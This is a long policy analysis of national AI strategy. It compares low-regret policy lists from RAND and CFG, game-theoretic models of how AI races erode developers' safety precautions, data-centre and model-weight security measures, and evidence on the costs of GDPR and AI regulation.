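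The proposed transparency law is harder to call low-regret. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require AI companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and they think existing bills would achieve much of this. One is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The reporting requirement alone probably meets all five conditions. But the bill also contains much broader regulation, which Fist and colleagues chose not to assess, and Congress would be adopting that too if it passed the whole bill. The list's chip export controls are even harder to call low-regret, because Sullivan and Feldman expected them to help in only some of their eight worlds.

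### Steps that suit several strategies

Mazarr and Agachi start from a different problem. They credit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 with a wide range of short- and medium-term steps, but think the country still lacks a comprehensive strategy. Each of their six model strategies is built around a different national goal. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, presents them roughly like this:

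| Goal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Lead in frontier models and chips | Freely available models undermine the lead |
| Spread AI through the American economy | Disruption to jobs, cautious officials or safety failures slow adoption |
| Make the United States the hub of global AI networks | Other countries resist, or China subsidises alternatives |
| Make AI safe at home | Innovation slows and other countries ignore American rules |
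| Share the benefits among Americans | Inequality and distrust weaken democracy |
| Share the benefits with the world | Money runs short and China wins more partners |

Mazarr and Agachi offer their no-regret steps as the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy. Such steps are attractive because a government can take them before it has settled on a goal. CFG's scoring deals with disagreement about what will happen, but people who expect the same future may still disagree about the goals of AI policy.

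ChatGPT's summary ends with its own recommendations for American policymakers, including a permanent centre for AI strategy, safety institutions with enforcement powers, investment in diffusion and retraining, and infrastructure partnerships abroad. The summary doesn't identify any of these as RAND's no-regret steps, and enforcement powers would be an odd choice because people who put technological leadership first may well oppose them. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, a newsletter item about Mazarr's later work, contains steps that fit the idea better because they seem unlikely to hurt any national goal. They include AI competence in the public sector, AI skills throughout society, and reforms that use AI to cut bureaucracy.

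Frelinger and Mueller give much more specific advice, because they put avoiding disaster first in their AGI Rideout strategy. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter rivals' military uses of AI.

Mazarr's related proposal, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives a more concrete picture of this kind of resilience. He would disperse and conceal parts of America's AI infrastructure, defend and harden the rest, and build in spare capacity, to convince a rival that a first strike against it wouldn't work. He compares this to the nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, which he considers the true source of peace during the Cold War. He would also have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's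 AI programmes.

The claim that AGI Rideout is cheap is doubtful. An anonymous blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), quotes Frelinger and Mueller as calling it a "relatively low-cost strategy", and lists a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI among the strategy's proposals. The critique objects that dispersal, hardening and duplicate facilities would need major investment and would take engineers away from other work. It gives no cost estimate, but the objection is fair, because spare data centres are expensive and might never be needed for defence if AI progress plateaus or relations with China are good.

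The same critique argues that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country that had concentrated on riding out the transition might only postpone its defeat. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different speeds in different fields, so no country will suddenly gain complete dominance. This forecast may be right, but if it is wrong, AGI Rideout would have its highest regret. Mazarr partly guards against this by including continued investment in AI, so that the United States doesn't fall decisively behind.

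### What the lists have in common

The table compares the main proposals. A dash means that a measure isn't a main element of that proposal. The entries for Mazarr and Agachi combine their six strategies with the recommendations in ChatGPT's summary.

| Measure | CFG | Fist and colleagues | Mazarr and Agachi | Frelinger and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger government capacity on AI | Specialists at near-industry pay | A larger CAISI | A national strategy centre | New intelligence and response bodies |
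| Resilience to attacks and accidents | AI-powered cyber defence | Cyber and biological programmes | Rapid-response capacity | The core of the strategy |
| Safety research or testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| More compute at home | Special zones with fast permits | Easier construction of data centres | Part of the leadership strategy | – |
| Cooperation with other countries | Middle powers | National AI institutes | Infrastructure partnerships | – |
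| Wider use of AI | AI-ready industries and common rules | A condition for every measure | A strategy of its own | – |
| Verification | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Intelligence on rivals' AI | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Tax-base planning | Yes | – | – | – |
| Unified capital markets | Yes | – | – | – |
| Pathogen detection and stockpiles | – | Yes | – | – |
| Tighter chip export controls | – | Yes | – | – |
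| Countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons | – | – | – | Yes |

Government capacity and resilience appear in all four columns, and both are useful on any timeline. Resilience may even be a competitive advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, explores four scenarios in which AI accidents and misuse harm countries to different degrees, and argues that modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive lead. Such scenarios can show how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

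Agreement among these four lists is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent lists would be, because RAND published two of them and CFG took part of its longlist from a report it had written with RAND Europe. The people who wrote the lists also belong to a fairly small community that takes very capable AI seriously. A trade union or finance ministry might have started with different options.

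Some of the differences reflect each place's circumstances. Europe lacks capital for large AI companies, so CFG wants to unify European capital markets. The United States and its allies make the best chips and the machines that produce them, so they can consider restricting exports. A country with neither Europe's capital shortage nor this lead in chips can't copy either list, but it could use the same process to draw up its own.

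### How much the scores can support

CFG acknowledges that its scores rest on expert judgement and are indicative, not precise. Each scorecard shows one rating per dimension, so readers can't tell whether the seven evaluators agreed. The report is also inconsistent about which options are very urgent. Its opening summary and scorecards identify the same six, but its conclusion replaces two of them, government expertise and research to protect models against misuse, with simpler digital regulation and semiconductor leverage, which each score only 2 for urgency. A minister who read only the conclusion could miss the option that comes closest to being robust everywhere.

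CFG also wrote the scenarios, compiled the options and supplied the evaluators. This is normal for a policy report, but it meant that nobody was assigned to look for a future in which the list fails. RAND's robust decision making uses a computer to search for such futures. An obvious candidate is a crash in AI investment that leaves data centres half empty, since CFG's plateau scenario assumes that adoption continues. The fast-permit zones would probably still be a good policy in such a crash, because private investors would bear most of the loss, but the CERN for AI, which CFG says must be very large to be worth having, might not be.

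None of the published scores compares an option with the best alternative use of the same money, as a regret calculation would. The top-ten votes come closest, because each evaluator had to leave out at least thirty options. CFG used the votes to select its twenty options but doesn't show them on the scorecards, so a finance ministry can't tell from the list whether its next €100 million should go to cyber defence or to safety research.

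A deeper problem is that CFG scored each option separately, even though the options depend on one another. For example, a CERN for AI needs the compute that the special zones are supposed to attract, and Europe's threat to withhold chip-making technology isn't credible while Europe depends on other countries for energy. CFG warns that the portfolio is not "a menu for cherry-picking" and that implementing part of it doesn't deliver part of the results, but admits that its method doesn't capture these dependencies.

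If the warning is right, several options are robust only if others succeed. Even if each of the twenty had an independent 80 per cent chance of adoption, the chance of adopting them all would be about 1 per cent. CFG itself gives three of them the lowest score for political tractability: unified capital markets, tax reform and reduced dependence on foreign energy, materials and security. European governments will almost certainly adopt only part of the portfolio, so they need to know what each option is worth without the rest.

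CFG's report lists what member states can begin without waiting for the EU: hiring experts, planning for changes in tax revenue, deploying defensive AI, building secure data centres and teaching the public about synthetic media. These make a better low-regret list than the report's full list of twenty, although only the larger states could afford a secure data centre of their own. Semiconductor leverage and the CERN for AI belong in a second group, which a government should fund in stages as the conditions they depend on are met.

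The scores also don't separately measure added danger, although CFG asked its evaluators to identify futures in which an option could be counterproductive. The conditions set by Fist and colleagues mostly guard against restricting AI too much. This gap matters most for measures that add capability. CFG considers more European compute critical in the Arms Race and Takeoff futures, which are also where another well-equipped competitor could most increase the pressure to cut corners on safety.

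## Which ways of competing add danger, and which add little?

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of how competitive pressure leads AI developers to spend less on safety. The models are useful for tracing which changes in a race make developers less careful. Governments can't use them to estimate how dangerous AI is, because the modellers choose the level of danger as an input.

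### A race in which caution costs speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

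A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss:

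s = µ / (e × n), or full precautions if µ is at least e × n.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams take half of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases, again with µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
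| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. (There is an exception outside the table. If µ is large and teams know only their own capability, extra teams lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.)

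Information about teams' capabilities also raises the risk, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that learns it is weak takes more chances, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes a tenth of full precautions.

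These results assume that precautions are chosen once and cannot be changed, and that caution always reduces speed. Where customers insist on safety, as they do with self-driving cars, caution may reduce speed only slightly.

### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Governments often try to make compute cheaper, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what this does to safety. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance p and safety s:

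p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves. A and B are constants that measure how productive the developer is. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance.

For identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, and raises safety if θ is smaller. The reason is that multiplying all of a developer's compute by k multiplies its safety odds by k^(α − θβ). Take α = β = 0.5 and a developer with odds of 9 to 1, or a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If it quadruples both kinds of compute, its performance doubles. With θ = 0.5 the chance of disaster falls to about 7 per cent, but with θ = 1.5 it rises to about 14 per cent. (The paper's introduction states the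 condition the wrong way round. Its formal claim and its algebra both support the version here.)

Whether cheap compute is dangerous depends on how much safety improves with compute, which is hard to estimate. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on this than on how performance improves with compute.

A government can increase the danger by giving a modest subsidy to only its most careful developer. The less careful rival falls behind and cuts its precautions to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for this with extra safety work. Jensen and colleagues tried cases in which one developer considered a disaster twice as bad as the other did. In many of them, it was safer to subsidise the less careful developer, because it then felt less pressure to cut precautions and its careful rival was less inclined to cut them in response.

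If a subsidy is so large that rivals practically can't compete, however, the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This assumes the developer cares only about winning. One that also wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake would use some of that compute for speed. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

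### Secrecy, speed and the size of the prize

In newer models, developers can react to one another, which changes the result about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back together, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

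Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues got the opposite result because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that sees its rival slowing down can't slow down in return. AI development involves many decisions over years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably applies better here.

How much more the winner gets than the loser also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Each player faces the same catastrophe whoever wins, so its size doesn't deter anyone from racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the winner of a race between two countries gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. Suppose racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Even a country certain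 to win the race can then expect only 0.85, while two evenly matched countries that both stop can each expect 1 − W/2. Both are therefore better off stopping whenever W is below 0.3.

Besides the mathematical models, there is a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. This fits the worry about subsidies that leave a rival trailing, though a company with billions invested may behave very differently from participants in a laboratory game.

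*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, it takes 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as inputs, not findings of the paper. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a delay to 69 months would require the rule to cut research from 50 per cent of compute to about 0.06 per cent, which is close to a halt.

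### Eight measures compared

Based on these models, the table rates eight national measures by whether they make the prize bigger, bring rivals closer together, add a competitor, speed up frontier research or weaken precautions. The last measure concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The ratings are rough judgements and would change with a measure's design.

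| Measure | Effect on competitive position | Main effect on danger | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption support | Raises output across the economy | Sales help to pay for frontier research | Low |
| Skilled immigration | Widens the pool of engineers | Some recruits speed up frontier research | Low |
| Electricity and data centres | More compute, sooner | Supply both everyday use and frontier training | Low to medium |
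| Chip manufacturing | A safer supply, after many years | Cheaper compute later | Low to medium |
| Subsidies for frontier training | Better national models | Rivals cut corners to keep up | Medium to high |
| State-run crash programme | A chance of a decisive lead | More secrecy and enmity, less time for testing | High |
| Looser safety rules | Faster releases | Weaker precautions | Low to high, depending on the rule |
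| Protection of model weights | Preserves a lead | Fewer thefts by rivals and criminals | Usually negative |

### Does adoption decide which powers rise?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for adoption. He argues that great powers rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies than by inventing them first. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review his book in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which includes his reply.

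In the first industrial revolution, Britain's strength was a large class of mechanical and civil engineers who spread mechanisation across many industries. In the second, Germany made famous breakthroughs in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts almost everywhere. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, and Japan never overtook it. In each case, Ding gives most of the credit to training that produced many competent engineers, as well as a few brilliant ones.

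Daniel Drezner, one of Ding's critics, objects that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that few politicians will wait decades for the benefits. David Kang thinks Japan's smaller population is a simpler explanation for why it failed to catch up, and points out that China, with four times as many people as the United States, could match American output with a quarter of the American income per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan was a serious challenger, with an income per head that peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which institutions make diffusion work, since Ding mostly identifies them in hindsight. They also ask whether AI might be different because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. If so, the country that builds the best AI might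 not have to wait for its workforce to learn how to use it.

The 2026 evidence doesn't settle this. European businesses have kept up with American ones in using AI, but according to Todd, AI has had no large effect on GDP yet. Ding would expect widespread use to have little effect on national output at this stage, since electricity took more than five decades to transform manufacturing. But the effect would also be small if AI mattered less than he thinks.

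America's lead at the frontier has lasted longer than some supporters of diffusion expected. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, used Ding's work in 2023 to argue for an American strategy built around adoption, partly because they thought China might be a year or two from making chips roughly as good as Nvidia's. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues estimated that American companies still had about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that their models were about eight months ahead. A lead of that length has some value to those companies, but it is too short for a country to neglect adoption.

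Adoption support is still one of the safer ways to compete. Customers and researchers use the same chips, so more adoption leaves less compute for frontier research in the short run, though the revenue later pays for more chips. A government can reduce the remaining danger by training engineers and improving public services instead of subsidizing purchases of the frontier companies' next releases.

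Skilled immigration has similar benefits if the new engineers work in hospitals, factories and government. Ding thinks the United States would harm itself by turning away Chinese students, who add to its supply of AI engineers. A few elite researchers could have a larger effect on danger by changing employers. In the model with full information, the leader becomes more careful if they join it from the second-placed developer, because its lead grows, and less careful if they move the other way.

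### Electricity, data centres and chips

Power stations and data centres are harder to judge because a government can't easily build them for adoption alone. The same site can be used to train a frontier model one month and to run a hospital's AI tools the next. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that running models and continuing research appear to take a growing share of spending, which training used to dominate. Steering new capacity towards customers would have a limited effect. In Gan's model, halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22, because total compute doubles every six months.

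How soon a data centre gets its electricity matters more for competitiveness than energy prices or tax incentives, according to a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Yet governments keep offering tax breaks. The Federation of American Scientists cites a report that at least ten American states each lost more than $100 million a year in revenue this way. If Carnegie is right, much of that money would have been better spent on grid connections.

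Fist and colleagues cite projections that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. Fist and colleagues want Congress to speed up grid connections for data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is strained. They also want to stop any one state from blocking a transmission line that serves several states. Both reforms would also help other users of the grid.

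Fist and colleagues report that a large majority of Americans in a recent Gallup poll opposed an AI data centre in their own area, and that local opposition or other obstacles blocked or delayed dozens of projects, if not more, in the first quarter of 2026. New York has paused permits for the largest sites, Texas halted new grid approvals until it completed an audit, and fourteen states were considering moratoria.

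Some of this opposition is reasonable, because residents may pay for new power lines while the profits go elsewhere. The Institute for Progress proposes zones that communities can choose to join in return for legally guaranteed benefits, such as direct payments, school funding or compute for a local university. Developers would have to supply or buy enough new electricity and pay for grid upgrades. They would also have to protect other customers from the cost if demand for AI fell, which is the condition that would do most to keep the policy low-regret.

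A moratorium on building data centres is a poor way to make AI safer. It blocks compute for hospitals as well as for frontier research, and it may push data centres abroad. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS, data centres outside the West will be especially vulnerable to attack.

Chip factories affect danger in much the same way as data centres, but take longer to build. They can also give a country less than it expects. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how a country with plenty of chips may stop growing because it lacks the electricity or water to run them. A domestic chip supplier could improve safety by letting the government offer developers cheaper compute on condition that they meet safety standards. Using export controls to deny chips to rivals is a separate policy with different risks.

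### Paying for a faster race

Subsidies for frontier training tend to add the most danger when they succeed. A country that pays for a model that remains far behind the leaders gains little, but it gives the leaders no reason to change what they do. If the subsidised developer catches up, every developer at the frontier has a close rival. The main exception is the very large subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' model, which leaves one developer without serious competition. Few countries could afford that, and it would concentrate a great deal of power in one company.

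Merging several companies into one state-run crash programme may be no safer than a subsidy, even though Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers. Under their formulas, with µ = 1 and every capability known, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 67 per cent chance of disaster, and so do two national programmes with an enmity of 1. In this case, doubling the distrust between competitors cancels the benefit of reducing their number from five to two.

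The formulas leave out other reasons for concern. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of checking whether AI has become too capable to control. These checks help only if developers are willing to stop when they find a problem, and a racing government is unlikely to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, so the public hears less about the risks.

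Looser rules are cheaper than either policy. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that America's private sector must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" to keep its lead. Simplifying planning permits or speeding up government purchasing adds little danger and helps diffusion. Weakening the tests that developers run on dangerous capabilities is riskier. In Armstrong and colleagues' basic model, a team that cuts precautions gains an advantage until the others do the same. Each team then has the same chance of winning as before, but a disaster is more likely. How much safety rules weaken a country's competitive position is disputed.

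Rules that require safety work may not fully offset the pressure to race. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

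### Protecting model weights

A rival can catch up cheaply by stealing a model's weights, and theft can also put a dangerous model in the hands of criminals. Protecting weights helps a country keep its lead and reduces the danger. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted that if a state made stealing his company's models its top priority, it would succeed. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues judged that AI companies still couldn't prevent such thefts.

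One reason for this failure, according to *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, is that developers that spend enough on security to keep out the best state-backed hackers risk falling behind those that don't. A government can correct this market failure by requiring the same protection from every developer or by paying for some of it. The proposal would offer faster permits in return for better security. That makes particular sense for new sites, because IAPS finds that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start.

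Part of the work is affordable. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) describes buildings that could use existing technology to protect trained models from the most capable states. Fist and colleagues report RAND's cost estimates as $37–50 million for a small trial and $277–345 million for a version large enough for a big organisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. The larger secure facility would cost about as much as owning and running that data centre for two weeks.

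The comparison understates the cost of security because these facilities only run finished models. They have limited outside connections, fixed software and strict limits on who can enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergencies and trials. Research is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, warns that keeping research ideas from the best state spies could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel. Some of these measures would take years to prepare and would probably slow research.

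Governments don't have to buy all of this protection now. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the strongest protections so that the United States can use them later if it chooses. Building a trial facility and vetting key staff would be sensible first steps, since both take time. Even perfect security would not stop rivals from training their own models on the answers of a model that is open to customers.

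Security can also add danger if governments hide their models' capabilities as well as the weights. Rivals may then assume the worst, and Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that mutual restraint will be harder to sustain. A laboratory can keep its weights secure and still let outsiders test what the model can do.

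## Do safety measures weaken a country's competitive position or strengthen it?

Letting outsiders test a model takes staff time and may delay its release. Hardly anyone disputes that safety measures can impose this kind of burden, called a safety tax. But people disagree about whether it is large enough to change a country's standing in AI, and whether the benefits of safer AI offset some of it.

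### Europe as the cautionary tale

The most influential case that regulation holds back a whole economy comes from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In his 2024 report for the EU, *The future of European competitiveness*, he counted around 100 EU technology laws and over 270 digital regulators. In a passage reproduced in Collison's *Draghi on Europe*, he objects that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent harms that may never occur. One of his examples is the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of compute. On this view, small companies suffer most, and Lawfare reports that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms call regulation and paperwork their greatest challenge.

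Draghi's objection belongs to a wider argument for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technologies without asking first and governments step in only when there is evidence of serious harm. American regulators often work this way, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The opposite is the precautionary principle, under which developers have to prove a product safe before anyone adopts it. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argues that rules written to prevent the worst outcomes also stifle the best ones, such as breakthrough inventions. That argument is good for products whose failures are small and reversible, but much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the evidence of harm would come too late.

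Europe does lag behind the United States and China in AI. American companies received 61 per cent of the money invested in the world's main AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and EU companies 6 per cent, according to ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024). Draghi (2025) said in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* that American developers produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three.

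But the figures don't show that regulation caused the gap. The funding shares date from before any of the AI Act's duties applied. Draghi's report also attributes the gap to Europe's specialisation in mature industries such as cars, and notes that European companies spent €270 billion less on research and innovation than American ones in 2021. Lighter rules alone don't seem to be enough, since no other middle power has matched the two leaders.

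By September 2025 Draghi's complaint about the AI Act had narrowed. He said its first rules had taken effect without major complications, and that the codes of practice signed by most big developers had clarified their responsibilities. He wanted to pause the next stage, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as health and critical infrastructure. The heads of 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that July, PYMNTS reports. Draghi also wanted regulators to judge models after release, by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks.

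### What privacy law did to European technology

The best measurements of what European digital regulation costs come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and limits how companies collect and use personal data.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, uses two databases of venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019 to compare the change in Europe with the change in the United States. European ventures had 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS, the study's publisher. The effect was strongest for newer companies and for those that worked with data or sold to consumers, according to the paper's abstract.

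A boom in American deals for some unrelated reason would produce the same result. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, reduced this problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, on both sides of the Atlantic. A boom that lifted all American industries equally would cancel out. In data-dependent European industries, they found a 19.2 per cent relative fall in financing rounds with American investors and no European ones. This is better evidence of an effect, but it covers only one kind of deal, so it is weaker evidence about total investment. Two authors acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy research group, in an earlier version by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025).

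The most dramatic claim comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by about half. The paper's model of the market implies that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they would have had from apps. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), the apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3.3 per cent, so the apps that developers never launched probably matter more. The groups of apps that entered after GDPR contained 40 per cent fewer eventual successes.

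Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think Google caused most of this. They point out that Google first purged outdated apps on a large scale in 2018, and that app numbers began to fall more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's app store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Google also changed how it reviewed and recommended apps, which could explain part of the fall in new ones. Their objection has little bearing on one piece of evidence, a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably did reduce the supply of apps, but by less than the headline figures.

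Draghi cites research showing that GDPR raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. The figure is close to that of Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, who used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing company. European firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent, relative to similar American firms. Demirer and colleagues calculated that this is how firms would behave if data had become 22 per cent more expensive. Yet total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, because most firms spend much more on computing than on data. Anyone who quotes the first number without the second makes the law look far more expensive than it was. (For a company that trains AI models on web data, the effect could be larger than this average.)

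GDPR applies to firms of any size, and according to Jiménez Hernández it affected more than 20 million of them. Its effects are therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen if the AI Act's high-risk rules reach thousands of hospitals, banks and small software companies, but a poor guide to the effects of a law that covers a few frontier developers.

### What AI rules cost

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws of the second kind. They mostly require developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and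 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Most cost figures for AI rules are forecasts, not records of what companies spent. Several come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, who thinks governments underestimate compliance costs. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares official estimates with answers from chatbots he asked to act as a compliance officer. The federal reporting rule in the table, which the Biden administration proposed, would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

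| Rule | Who has to comply | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule | At most 15 companies | 333 hours a year each (official); 280 to 1,140 in the first year (chatbots) |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Developers of frontier models | 1,070 to 2,810 hours each in the first year (chatbots) |
| EU AI Act, strictest draft rules for general-purpose models | Developers of large models | 0.07 to 1.34% of the investment in each model |
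| California's privacy risk assessments | Up to 52,326 businesses | 120 hours each in the first year (official); 90 to 580 (chatbots) |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Up to 52,326 businesses | 240 to 360 hours each in the first year (official); 80 to 730 (chatbots) |

The RAISE Act estimate comes from a later AEI analysis, which concludes that a developer would need about one full-time employee to comply. Even 2,810 hours at $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in California's official assessment, would cost about $283,000, or 0.06 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The chatbots' guesses for the federal rule differ by a factor of four, so the exact figure is unreliable, and New York has amended the law since the analysis. But the estimate would have to be 18 times too low before compliance cost such a company even 1 per cent of its revenue.

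The European figure comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to find low costs. At the highest percentage in the analysis, a developer that invests $100 million in a model would pay $1.34 million to comply. Both an advocate and a critic of regulation have produced cost estimates that are small compared with a frontier developer's spending.

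AI developers already do some of the work that safety rules require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in a draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI with documents published by more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Where a company already runs a test, a legal duty to run it adds little cost. The comparison doesn't assess whether the companies comply, however. The duty may also add more cost later, if competition from a close rival tempts a company to drop tests it used to run voluntarily.

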